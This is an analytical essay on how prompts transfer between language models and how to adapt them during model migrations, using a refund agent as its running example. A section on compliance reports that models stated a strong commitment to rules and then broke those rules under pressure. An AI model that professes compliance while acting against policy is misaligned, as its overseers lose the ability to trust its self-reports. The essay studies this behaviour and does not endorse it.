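The second line of the refund agent's prompt, "Keep messages to the customer short", would therefore be useful on Opus 5. On GPT-5.6, it might produce a message that confirms the refund but leaves out the amount or the date. OpenAI suggests stating what a short answer must include, which should also make the line's effect depend less on how long the model's messages are by default.

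Advice on telling a model to check its work differs even between models from one company. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, so Anthropic tells developers to delete lines such as "double-check your answer", which add cost without improving the result. For long tasks on Claude Fable 5, however, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends an explicit instruction to check the work at regular intervals using separate agents. A developer who moves a long-running agent between these two models may have to add or remove that instruction.

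The vendors publish almost no data to support these claims about defaults. But they see far more of their models' output than anyone else, and Anthropic charges by the token, so it has no obvious commercial reason to tell customers to delete instructions. Developers can also test the claims in a few minutes by comparing the length of 100 replies from each model.

### Worked examples

Google recommends always including worked examples in a prompt. In one of its illustrations, a model turns food orders into JSON. Given only a written instruction, the model returned a quantity of zero for items that nobody had ordered. It left those items out when the prompt included one example that omitted them, along with the opening label of the answer.

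Examples also make models less sensitive to the rest of the prompt, and in the ARC tests they did so significantly for every model tested. They seem to work partly by showing the format. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* cites a 2022 finding that examples help even when their content is irrelevant. Some examples also work well across models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened sets of examples from two of the source models worked on all five other models.

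In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic says that examples of how to use a tool confine its newest models to a narrow range of approaches. It recommends designing the tool's parameters clearly instead, for instance by listing the allowed values. In its general guide, Anthropic still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. The two positions are compatible if examples help when there is one right form and hurt when the model should look for its own approach. The refund call has one right form, so an example should do little harm. An agent that investigates a suspicious series of claims might do better without one.

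### Position and markup

Models also differ in which part of a long prompt they use best. *You should be rewriting your prompts* (Leiter, 2025) reports results from a study of two open model families in five languages. Qwen did slightly better when the relevant passage was near the end, and Llama did better when it was near the start, though Llama's results varied more between languages. Leiter, a developer, saw a similar difference in 2023, when an open model worked best with the most relevant example last and models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked best with it first.

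The effect of an instruction's position can also change between versions. Anthropic says that earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context, so the prompt for Claude Code repeated some of them, but it has since deleted the repeats. For Opus 5, it still suggests a short reminder about length near the end of a long prompt. Google and Anthropic both recommend putting long documents first and the question last, so that order is a sensible default for a prompt that has to work on both companies' models.

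There is less evidence on markup. Leiter found that a prompt with XML tags worked well on Claude 3.5 but much less well on GPT-4, and that OpenAI's older models did well with Markdown. Training data is a plausible reason XML suited Claude, since an Anthropic employee said in 2024 that Claude's training data contained a lot of it. But Leiter is reporting experience rather than a controlled test, and the models are old.

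### When only the version changes

A version update is the clearest test most developers will get of a prompt's portability, because the vendor changes the model while the prompt stays the same. The test is imperfect because the vendor may also change the tokenizer, effort levels and other defaults.

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Critics objected that part of this drop came from a change of format, because the June version wrapped its code in Markdown's triple backticks and the test tried to run these as part of the program. They are right that this makes the drop a poor measure of GPT-4's programming ability, but the same format change could still break an agent.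 Payment code that expects bare JSON would reject a correct refund call wrapped in backticks.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe a case from a product in use. Their company, Tursio, sells a search tool that turns questions about a business's data into database queries, with an average of 33 model calls per question. They built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI retired that model with a year's notice, and then retired its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview, with three months' notice. Tursio's test suite gave these results:

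| Model | Prompts | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | Original | 100% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Original | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Original | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | Rewritten | 100% |

Many of the failures came from instructions missing from the original prompts. When a question mentioned "the last three months", GPT-4.1 failed to sort the results by date because the prompt had no instruction to do so. Both newer models invented nonexistent columns. GPT-4.5-preview also wrote messages such as "could not find" where the parser required structured output.

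The rewritten prompts spell these things out. In Tripathi and colleagues' example, the original prompt had three short instructions followed by examples. The new version specifies an exact output format and adds eight rules, including one to infer columns that the question only implies, which GPT-4 had done without being told. One of the new prompt's examples requires records to be from after January 2018 and before August 2009, which is impossible. The tests still passed, which fits the idea that examples mainly teach the format.

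Even a drop of 2 or 3 points matters because Tursio's customers run thousands of queries a day. If 2% of them failed, that would be 20 failures per thousand. The first migration took a couple of months. The team then built a set of 110 test questions from production workloads, and says the questions and a structured procedure have cut migration time to a couple of weeks.

This case is good evidence that a new model version can break a finished prompt and that rewriting the prompt can repair it. It is weaker evidence that the new prompts suit GPT-4.1 in particular. The team had refined the original prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so any other model could only tie or do worse with them. They also did not report how GPT-4-32k did with the rewritten prompts, which may be better for any model.

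Vendors' advice on reusing old prompts varies by release. Anthropic says that prompts written for Opus 4.8 work well with Opus 5, and its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that prompts for Fable 5 should work without changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI told developers not to treat GPT-5.5 as a drop-in replacement and to start again from the smallest prompt that works.

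Anthropic and OpenAI now recommend shorter prompts. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66%. Tursio's prompts grew from a few lines to a page, but that was with GPT-4.1, a much older model.

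Both companies' results measure sensitivity, because each compares two prompts on the same models. To show that the long prompts had been fitted to older models, the companies would also have to run the short prompts on those models and find that they did worse than the long ones. Anthropic says that older models needed the extra rules, for example to stop Claude Code from deleting files or writing incorrect comments, but it gives no scores.

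### The scaffold is part of the prompt

The text that a scaffold adds to the prompt, such as tool descriptions, instruction files and reminders, can also suit one model better than another. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test. These figures include more than the effect of the text, because a scaffold also brings its own tools and sampling settings.

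No single scaffold is best for every model. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B at its recommended temperature scored 7.5 percentage points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent, while Devstral-2 scored 28.6 points lower. Both gaps are far too large to be noise, so the reversal is much stronger evidence of a fit between model and scaffold than any vendor's statement, but it doesn't show which part of the scaffold is responsible.

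Scaffolds also keep features that made sense for an earlier model. Some force the agent to summarise its progress after every few tool calls, and Anthropic suggests removing this for Opus 4.7, which gives regular updates anyway. Others show the model how many tokens of context it has left. Anthropic advises against this for Fable 5, because the model sometimes responds by cutting its work short or suggesting a new session.

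Instruction files are easy to overlook because different people may have written them at different times. OpenAI strongly recommends checking every one that GPT-6 Astra can read, since the model is more sensitive to them and may stop work when they are unclear or contradict each other. Anthropic found such conflicts in its own use of Claude Code, where a single request could contain one instruction to document the code as appropriate and another not to add comments. Anthropic also warns that files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

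The conversation so far is part of the prompt, and a different model may have written it. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested every pairing of nine models, with one model writing the conversation and the other answering the last turn. Scores rose or fell by about 0.04 in the more notable cases and barely changed when both models came from the GPT-5 family. The tests covered question answering and instruction following, so they don't show what happens when an agent continues from another model's tool calls. This can happen in ordinary use. When Opus 5 refuses a request, Anthropic lets developers automatically send it to another model, such as Opus 4.8, so an agent that uses this feature needs a prompt that works on both.

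## How well prompts transfer to another model

A prompt tuned for one model usually still works on another, but it often does worse than a prompt tuned for the new model. Published results range from a loss of 11 points to a small gain, partly because researchers compare the transferred prompt with different baselines.

### Two measures of transfer

The source model is the one for which a developer tuned the prompt, and the target model is the one to which the developer moves it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, define the transfer gap as the target's score with the source's best prompt minus the target's score with its own best prompt. If A(M, p) is the score of model M with prompt p, then

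$$\text{transfer gap} = A(M_t, p^*_s) - A(M_t, p^*_t)$$

where s stands for the source, t for the target, and an asterisk for the best prompt. Other researchers compare the transferred prompt with a plain prompt, p₀, that nobody has tuned. That gives a transfer gain:

$$\text{transfer gain} = A(M_t, p^*_s) - A(M_t, p_0)$$

Suppose the new model scores 70 with a plain prompt, 74 with the old model's best prompt and 80 with its own best prompt. The transferred prompt scores 4 points higher than the plain prompt but 6 lower than the new model's best. Teams could therefore correctly report that prompts transfer well or badly, depending on which of those two scores they compare against.

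The gain minus the gap is 4 − (−6), or 10 points, which is how much tuning helps on the target model. If tuning adds only a point or two, the gap can't be large unless the transferred prompt does worse than the plain one. Gaps will therefore tend to be small in studies of models that barely respond to tuning.

The gap is measured against the best prompt found, since nobody can try every prompt. A transferred prompt sometimes beats that one, which puts the gap above zero. This couldn't happen if the comparison were with the best possible prompt.

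Chance can also make the gap look wider than it is. Suppose ten prompts are equally good on the target model, but each measured score varies at random by about 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, so an equally good prompt from another model will seem about 3 points worse. Scoring the highest-scoring prompt again on fresh questions removes this error.

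### Between GPT-5 and Llama

Wang and colleagues measured the prompt-transfer gap in both directions between GPT-5, which OpenAI hosts, and Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights anyone can download. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Prompt tuned for | Score on GPT-5 | Score on Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.39% | 68.70% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.95% | 79.47% |

Llama scores 10.8 points lower with GPT-5's prompt than with its own, a difference of about 18 problems. GPT-5 scores 2.44 points lower with Llama's prompt, a difference of 4 problems. Each model does best with its own prompt, as we would expect if prompts fit particular models. If one prompt were simply better written, both models would do best with it. However, the evidence from GPT-5 is a difference of only four problems.

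The two losses are also hard to compare because HumanEval is so easy for GPT-5 that almost any sensible prompt will score well. GPT-5's failures rise from 1 to 5, a larger factor than Llama's rise from about 34 to 51. Llama's prompt is still the better choice for a developer who needs one prompt for both models, because it lowers GPT-5's score only a little and raises Llama's a lot.

Wang and colleagues report exactly the same score, 68.70%, for Llama with a prompt from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The match could be chance, or both results could come from a single prompt or a single set of runs. The 11-point gap is therefore less certain than it looks.

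They also tried GPT-4o's prompt on two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and compared it with prompts their search method had found for each model. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | o3, GPT-4o's prompt | o3, own prompt | o4-mini, GPT-4o's prompt | o4-mini, own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 92.3 | 98.4 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| MBPP | 77.9 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 79.6 |
| APPS | 32.7 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 39.3 |
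| xCodeEval | 66.0 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| CodeContests | 48.6 | 58.8 | 40.1 | 47.9 |

All ten gaps are in the same direction, averaging 6.3 points for o3 and 2.9 for o4-mini. For both models, the largest gap is on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. However, Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4o's prompt can also be seen as a default prompt. If so, the table mostly shows that a tuned prompt beats an untuned one. The 70 and the 74 in the worked example would then be the same number, and we couldn't tell how much of the shortfall comes from using a prompt fitted to the wrong model.

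The size of the gap also depends on how hard someone searched for the target model's best prompt. On CodeContests, o4-mini scored 47.9% with the prompt in the table and 56.2% with one from a rival search method, so the gap is 8 or 16 points depending on which prompt is used as its best. The rival method had tuned its prompt on 50 of the test questions, which probably inflated its score. On HumanEval, a prompt that software had adapted for Llama scored 79.88%, slightly above the supposed best prompt for Llama.

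This suggests that a prompt can leave a model several points, and occasionally ten, below what tuning could achieve. The evidence for larger claims is thin because the models are old and one of the benchmarks is nearly saturated. The paper also proposes a tool for closing the gap, so the researchers had some reason to look for large gaps.

### Gains over a plain prompt

Results are more mixed in studies that include a plain prompt for comparison. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hosted and open models on the same 559 chess puzzles. Most of the models were recent, but none was among the most expensive. The plain prompt was one sentence asking for the best move. The researchers then ran up to six automatic prompt optimisers on each model. These programs repeatedly revise a prompt and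 keep the versions that score best.

No optimiser improved the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, so the researchers took the best prompt from each of the other seven models and tried it on all the models it had not come from. That made 49 pairs of prompt and model. The model did better with the transferred prompt than with the plain prompt in 31 pairs, worse in 16 and the same in two.

The 49 results aren't independent, because they come from only seven prompts. The prompt from the model Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models, by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. Without that prompt, there are 24 improvements and 16 declines. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite accompanied the largest improvement on its own model, about 7.6 points, but made five of the other seven worse. How much a prompt helps the model it came from is evidently a poor guide to how well it transfers to others.

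The chess results also provide both measures. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 14.5% of the puzzles with the plain prompt, 17.6% with Jev's prompt and 16.3% with the best prompt from its own optimisers. Jev's prompt therefore has a gain of 3.1 points over the plain prompt and a gap of +1.3 points over the best prompt from DeepSeek's own optimisers.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% with the plain prompt and 33.9% with its own best optimiser. Jev's prompt raised its score by at most 3.1 points, leaving it at least 4.5 points below the optimiser's result. As in the worked example with scores of 70, 74 and 80, the transfer looks like a success when measured by the gain over the plain prompt, but a failure when measured by the gap to the model's own best result.

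For the other seven models, tuning added about 2 points at most, which left little room for a gap. The researchers also chose the source prompts by their scores on the same 559 puzzles, so the transferred prompts may be slightly overfitted to them.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found that moving a tuned prompt to another model gave results 1.4% worse on average than that model's plain prompt. They tuned a prompt for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and tried it on the other ten. On each of 400 questions, the model had to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The result for a pair of models depended on which one the prompt was tuned for.

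On average, 90.4% of a model's answers stayed the same when it was given another model's prompt. About 38 of the 400 answers changed, but the net loss was only about 6 correct answers because most of the changes cancelled out, as they do when the inference engine changes.

These researchers also found that a new prompt mostly doesn't change the same answers on different models. They gave all eleven models the same ten alternative prompts and measured how far each prompt moved each model towards or away from each answer. The shift on one model explained only about 9% of the variation in the shift on another, and only about 10% even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose answers otherwise agreed closely. If rewording the refund agent's instructions fixes ten cases on the old model, there is little reason to expect it to fix the same ten on the new one.

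This test used classification tasks with one-word answers, so it provides little evidence about agents that write long outputs, where a prompt can help or harm in more ways.

### Direction and model size

Some evidence suggests that prompts transfer better from weaker models to stronger ones than the other way round. GPT-5 lost less performance with Llama's prompt than Llama did with GPT-5's. In the chess study, Jev solved only 7.3% of the puzzles with the plain prompt, yet its tuned prompt helped every stronger model. Lesort and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prompts from small models transferred to larger ones, while prompts from large models hurt the performance of smaller ones. This may be because a prompt needs more detail to work on a weak model, and a strong model can use the extra detail or ignore it.

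The pattern is unreliable, though. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started with a lower chess score than GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, but its prompt made most of the models that received it perform worse.

In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained a small model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used the same approach to steer a smaller and a larger Gemini model. The task was to find the first mistake in a piece of reasoning about nested brackets.

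| Model | Plain prompting | Prompting tuned for Flash | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (smaller) | 42.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 91.0% | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (larger) | 72.5% | 80.0% | 7.5 |

Most of the benefit did not transfer in either direction, even between models of the same generation from the same company. The test had fewer than 50 questions, so the gains on the smaller and larger models amount to two or three questions each and could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 28-point gain on Flash.

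Sayana and colleagues describe the result for Pro as reasonable forward compatibility, which is fair when compared with the plain prompt. They did not tune a prompt for Pro, so nobody can calculate how much Pro loses by using a transferred prompt instead of its own. But with the same tuned prompting, Pro scored 11 points below Flash, despite starting 9.5 points ahead. They acknowledge that Pro's prompts could improve further, and the loss from transfer may well be larger than the gain over the plain prompt.

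Model size predicts transfer even less well when the prompts are very short. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, the prompt that transferred best came from a model with 9 billion parameters, ahead of prompts from models with 70 and 72 billion. Knowing which of two models is larger gives a developer only a weak hint about which direction of transfer will work better, so it can't replace a test.

### Which kinds of prompt travel

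That experiment also gives the clearest evidence on what makes a prompt portable. The researchers started with a 1,749-character worked example that showed a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. For each of six open models, they deleted pieces of the example for as long as the model still produced the same formulas. On average, they could delete 65% of the characters.

They then gave each shortened example to the other five models and measured how closely the output matched what the full example had produced. This similarity score is therefore neither a gap nor a gain as defined above.

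| Source model and temperature | Approximate length of shortened example | Average match on the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it, 0 | 90 tokens | 96.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 0 | 153 tokens | 88.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b, 0.5 | 97 tokens | 93.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b, 0 | 63 tokens | no valid output |

The two Qwen rows are the most informative because they share a source model. The 63-token example worked perfectly on Qwen-2.5-32b itself but failed on every other model. The 97-token version, which the search produced at temperature 0.5, worked on all of them. The shorter one had presumably lost something that only this Qwen model could fill in. The shortest example, 29 tokens from Llama-3.3-70B, matched less than half of the expected output on other models at temperature 0.

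So trimming a prompt until it barely works on one model is risky if the prompt may later be used on another. The deletion method is extreme, since no person would cut a prompt character by character, and it was tested on only one narrow task. Anthropic's and OpenAI's advice to shorten prompts for their newest models doesn't conflict with this, because it is about removing rules the model doesn't need. But a shop that shortens its refund prompt to the minimum for one model should keep the longer version for when it changes models.

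Here too, a model sometimes did better with an example from another model than with its own. Qwen-2.5-72b matched the expected output 90.8% of the time with its own shortened example and 100% of the time with those from three other models.

In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an optimiser called GRACE that compresses the prompt whenever it stops improving. The compression merges repeated instructions and replaces narrow, case-specific ones with broader guidance, which makes the prompt more general as well as shorter. They report that prompts tuned this way on DeepSeek-V3 transferred better to other models than prompts from rival optimisers. This is plausible, since compression removes details that fit only a few training cases. However, a prompt can outperform its rivals on a new model and still lose much of its original benefit, so the result helps in choosing how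 to tune a prompt but doesn't show how much of the benefit is lost in transfer.

In the chess study, the optimiser that did best on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite wrote short prompts made up mostly of worked examples, while the one that did best on Jev wrote much longer prompts with general advice about chess. The prompt optimised for Jev transferred well, but the one optimised for Flash Lite transferred badly. Explicit instructions may therefore transfer better than examples selected for one model, though this comparison includes only one prompt of each kind.

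An agent also carries notes about its earlier work, and their format seems to affect how well they transfer to another model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Goyal and Ray of four memory formats during a model upgrade. Records with fixed fields transferred reliably. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the switch between models. If the refund agent must remember that order A173 has already been refunded, a field such as `refund_paid: true` is safer than a sentence that one model wrote for itself.

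### Task success in agents

Most of the results so far come from models that answer once. Wang and colleagues also ran a few tests with agents and found that a single score can hide a transferred prompt's effects.

On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, tuning the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 15% to 18.75%. With o3, the tuned prompt did no better than the default. The gain on GPT-4o was itself very small, about three tasks if the benchmark had 80, as the percentages suggest.

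They then moved GPT-4o's tuned prompts to o3 on TravelPlanner, in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary:

| o3 on TravelPlanner | Default prompts | GPT-4o's tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered a plan | 58.9% | 82.8% |
| Common-sense constraints met | 41.0% | 64.0% |
| User's hard constraints met | 12.1% | 28.8% |
| Plans with no faults | 1.67% | 0.56% |

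The transferred prompts lowered results on the strictest measure but raised them a great deal on the others. The strictest measure is nearly useless here because it probably compares three successful plans with one. It is still the measure that matters to a traveller, and a benchmark that reported only that number would give the opposite impression from the rest of the table.

A scaffold can also make up for much of the performance lost when a prompt is reused on another model. Llama scored 68.7% on HumanEval with a single prompt written for GPT-4o. In a scaffold with separate agents for finding examples, planning, coding and debugging, Llama scored 87.6% with the prompts written for GPT-4o, against 92.7% when GPT-4o filled all four roles. Rewriting the prompts for Llama raised its score only to 87.8%, so most of the remaining difference probably came from the model. Replacing GPT-4o with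 Llama in the debugging role alone lowered the score to 88.4%, nearly as much as replacing it in all four roles. An agent that can test and repair its work seems to depend less on the exact wording of its prompt, as long as the repair step works.

### Following rules after a change of model

An agent can complete tasks as well as before and still become less careful about rules. Kang and colleagues tested this with three open models and 12 workplace scenarios, each from a different regulated field. Each scenario had eight versions, which varied the kind of pressure on the model and whether the prompt explicitly told it to comply. The model chose between options, some of which broke a rule, and was then challenged on its choice. All three models received the same role description and the same three memories of having resisted pressure.

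After the challenge, Gemma-4-31B chose a permitted option in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Gemma's leads of 3.3 points over GLM and 2.5 points over DeepSeek were statistically significant, the second only barely, but the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The 0.7-point difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not significant. Rerunning the same model changed its score by less than a point.

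These differences are neither gaps nor gains, because nobody had tuned the role description for any of the models. A closer match to the transfer gain comes from removing the description and memories while keeping the rules:

| Model | Rules only | Rules, role description and memories |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |

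The same text helped Gemma by 5.8 points, moving it from last to first, and had no significant effect on the other models. A shop that wrote this text for a Gemma agent and saw it work could easily assume that it would protect a GLM agent too.

The researchers could not have found the difference by asking the models. Before each scenario, they asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including the runs in which it later broke a rule. Telling the model that its underlying system had changed and that it should keep to its established principles had no significant effect.

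This experiment measured choices from a list, so a high score doesn't mean an agent is useful. A refund agent that refused every refund would never pay one that policy forbids, but it would fail every customer with a valid claim. A prompt may transfer well on compliance and badly on task success, or the reverse, so a shop needs to measure both.

None of these experiments measured the transfer gap for an agent doing long tasks on the strongest models of late 2026. The gap could be smaller for these agents, since newer models follow instructions better and can recover from more of their mistakes. It could also be larger, because an agent's prompt contains tool descriptions, reminders and memories that may each suit one model, and small errors can add up over hundreds of steps.

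The minimum test would be to tune a prompt for each of two models with equal effort, then run both prompts on both models, using tasks that weren't used for tuning. Each combination would need many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs of a coding agent can differ by several points, so with only one run per combination, researchers could easily miss a gap as large as the one Wang and colleagues found for GPT-5, or see one that isn't there.

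## Adapting a prompt to a new model

A developer can revise a prompt by hand for a new model, have software search for a better version, or have a model translate it using lessons from other prompts. Any of these methods can raise a prompt's score by several points but can also make the prompt much worse. If the new model is stronger, the unchanged prompt is often hard to beat, so it makes sense to test it first and adapt it only where it falls short.

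### Revising by hand

Some steps in vendors' migration guides don't involve the prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* points out that a managed agent with an advisor has a second model name to update, which a developer could easily miss. OpenAI suggests that developers moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 keep the same reasoning effort at first, then compare it with one level lower. OpenAI also provides a Codex skill that applies its guide's recommended changes to a whole project.

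For the prompt itself, OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 describes behaviours that developers may notice and offers text to correct each one. Suppose the shop moves its refund agent to GPT-6.2 Astra with this prompt:

```
For damaged items, check the payment history before issuing a refund.
Ask first if you are not sure what the customer wants.
Keep messages to the customer short.
```

A revised version might be:

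```
Before issuing any refund, check the payment history. If the shop has
already refunded the order, do not pay again.
If a customer reports a damaged, late or missing item and the policy
allows a refund, issue it without asking for confirmation.
In the message to the customer, state the order number, the amount and
when the money will arrive.
```

The first edit explicitly applies the check to every refund, so the prompt no longer relies on the model to extend it. The second is needed because Astra may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. The third specifies what the message must contain, since Astra already writes concisely. The first and third edits would probably help on any model, but the second could cause refunds that customers didn't want if it were used on a model that acts too readily.

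### Searching for a better prompt

A developer can instead run an automatic optimiser, such as the widely used MIPROv2, on the new model. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced the method MIPROv2 is based on. The optimiser writes candidate instructions, collects worked examples from successful runs, and tests combinations of the two. It chooses which combination to try next using a statistical model based on the scores so far.

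GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) relies more on written feedback. It runs a prompt on three training examples and shows the outputs, scores and any error messages to a model, which writes a revised prompt. For the refund agent, the feedback might be "paid order A173 twice". If the revision does better on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation example, so a prompt that solves an unusual case can still be chosen even if its average score is mediocre.

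Across six tasks, the prompt optimizer GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, and another optimizer, MIPROv2, raised it to 58.7%. Both optimizers started from very simple prompts, so a developer with a polished prompt has less to gain.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report a more realistic test in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. Their company, Verint, runs a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, and its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be retired. With the same prompt, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite answered about 5 percentage points more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers then tried several ways to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite. The table shows the estimated change in correct answers, in percentage points, and how often the model said it couldn't answer. HotpotQA is a public set of questions that take several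 documents to answer.

| Prompt | Change, internal test | Change, HotpotQA | No answer, internal test | No answer, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| By hand, key instructions in capitals | +2.6 | +1.7 | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| By hand, with a request for evidence | +2.0 | 0.0 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Amazon's prompt optimiser | +2.5 | −3.3 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| MIPROv2, scored by word overlap | +8.0 | −0.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
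| MIPROv2, scored by a model | +6.6 | −2.2 | 6.4% | 6.5% |

No version was clearly better on both tests. MIPROv2's gains look large on the internal test but disappear on HotpotQA, which is surprising because the optimiser had trained on other HotpotQA questions. The extra refusals are easier to explain, because the search rewarded refusing to answer. For half of the training questions, the team had swapped in irrelevant source text and made "I don't know" the right answer. Both tests were small, so a real gain of 2 or 3 points might not show up clearly.

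Searches can also fail badly. Wang and colleagues ran GEPA on a set of training problems and used the resulting prompt on other programming benchmarks. On HumanEval, Llama-3.1-70B scored 35.98% with this prompt and 68.70% with GPT-4o's unchanged prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that GEPA's prompts can overfit to the training problems. Yet MIPROv2 failed even when it tuned its prompt on 50 questions from the test benchmark. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, o4-mini's score fell from 79.1% to 16.0%. A drop that large looks more like a broken output format than a loss of programming ability, and reading a few outputs would probably reveal the problem.

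The choice of training cases matters too. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (Li, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) focused on cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. For the refund agent, these are the customers who would be worse off after the change of model. When the new model was the weaker of the two, adapting the old prompt in this way, with 50 training examples per task, worked about as well as optimising from scratch, or better.

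### Protecting instructions that already work

A prompt optimiser that learns only from failures can delete a useful instruction, because the failures don't show what the instruction was preventing. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "instruction loss" and proposes a method, TRAS, to prevent it.

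TRAS runs the old prompt on a batch of examples with the new model and separates right answers from wrong ones. It queries a model for changes to the prompt that would fix the wrong answers and, separately, for the parts of the prompt that produced the right answers and should stay. It makes each query twice and merges the replies so that one odd suggestion carries less weight. A model then rewrites the prompt to follow both sets of advice, and the cycle repeats.

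Davari and colleagues moved prompts tuned on GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and compared TRAS with an ordinary search that learns only from errors:

| Task | Old prompt, unchanged | After ordinary search | After TRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 74.2% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| Naming shapes from code | 58.2% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Questions about a table | 95.8% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| Similarity of biomedical sentences | 72.2% | 76.1% | 88.3% |
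| Whether one statement follows from another | 80.3% | 78.7% | 87.5% |

The ordinary search made the prompt worse on three of the five tasks. The same search reached a higher final score on four of the five when it started from a minimal prompt instead of the old one, although the difference was clear on only two. This gives some support to OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5, as reported by The Decoder, to start again from the smallest prompt that works.

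TRAS did best on every task, but it is unclear how much of its lead comes from preserving the old prompt. It may simply be a better optimiser, since it also beat the ordinary search by 3.5 to 11 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where both started from minimal prompts. The test sets were also small, so the 12-point lead on biomedical sentences amounts to about five questions out of 40.

TRAS also can't protect a rule that its examples never use. If a rule about gift cards matters in one refund case in 200, a training set of 30 cases has only a 14% chance of including such a case. Without one, TRAS would have no success to credit to the rule, so a rewrite could drop the rule without lowering the score.

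### Changing only the structure and the interface

Another way to limit the damage is to forbid changes to part of the prompt. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) does this, dividing a prompt into three parts. The meaning covers the task and its rules, such as the shop's refund policy. The structure covers the form of the output, such as the JSON fields and what to write when a value is missing. The interface covers the conventions of a particular model, such as message roles and the chat template.

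The software keeps the meaning word for word and searches over the other two parts. It first reads the new model's documentation and turns it into instructions for adapting the prompt. It then generates versions, rejects any that produce invalid JSON or break a policy, and scores the rest by

$$U = J - \lambda R$$

where J is accuracy on a small development set, R is a penalty for rule violations and unstable output, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the winner fails its checks on separate data or scores clearly worse than the old prompt, the software keeps the old prompt.

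Venkataraman and colleagues tested this on 128,000 labelled examples from a product catalogue. The model had to extract attributes such as colour and screen size. The table gives F1 scores for text-only prompts.

| Model | Old prompt reused | Automatic adaptation | Expert's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.1% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Nova Pro | 74.8% | 76.3% | – |
| Nova Premier | 77.5% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
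| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7% | 78.3% | – |
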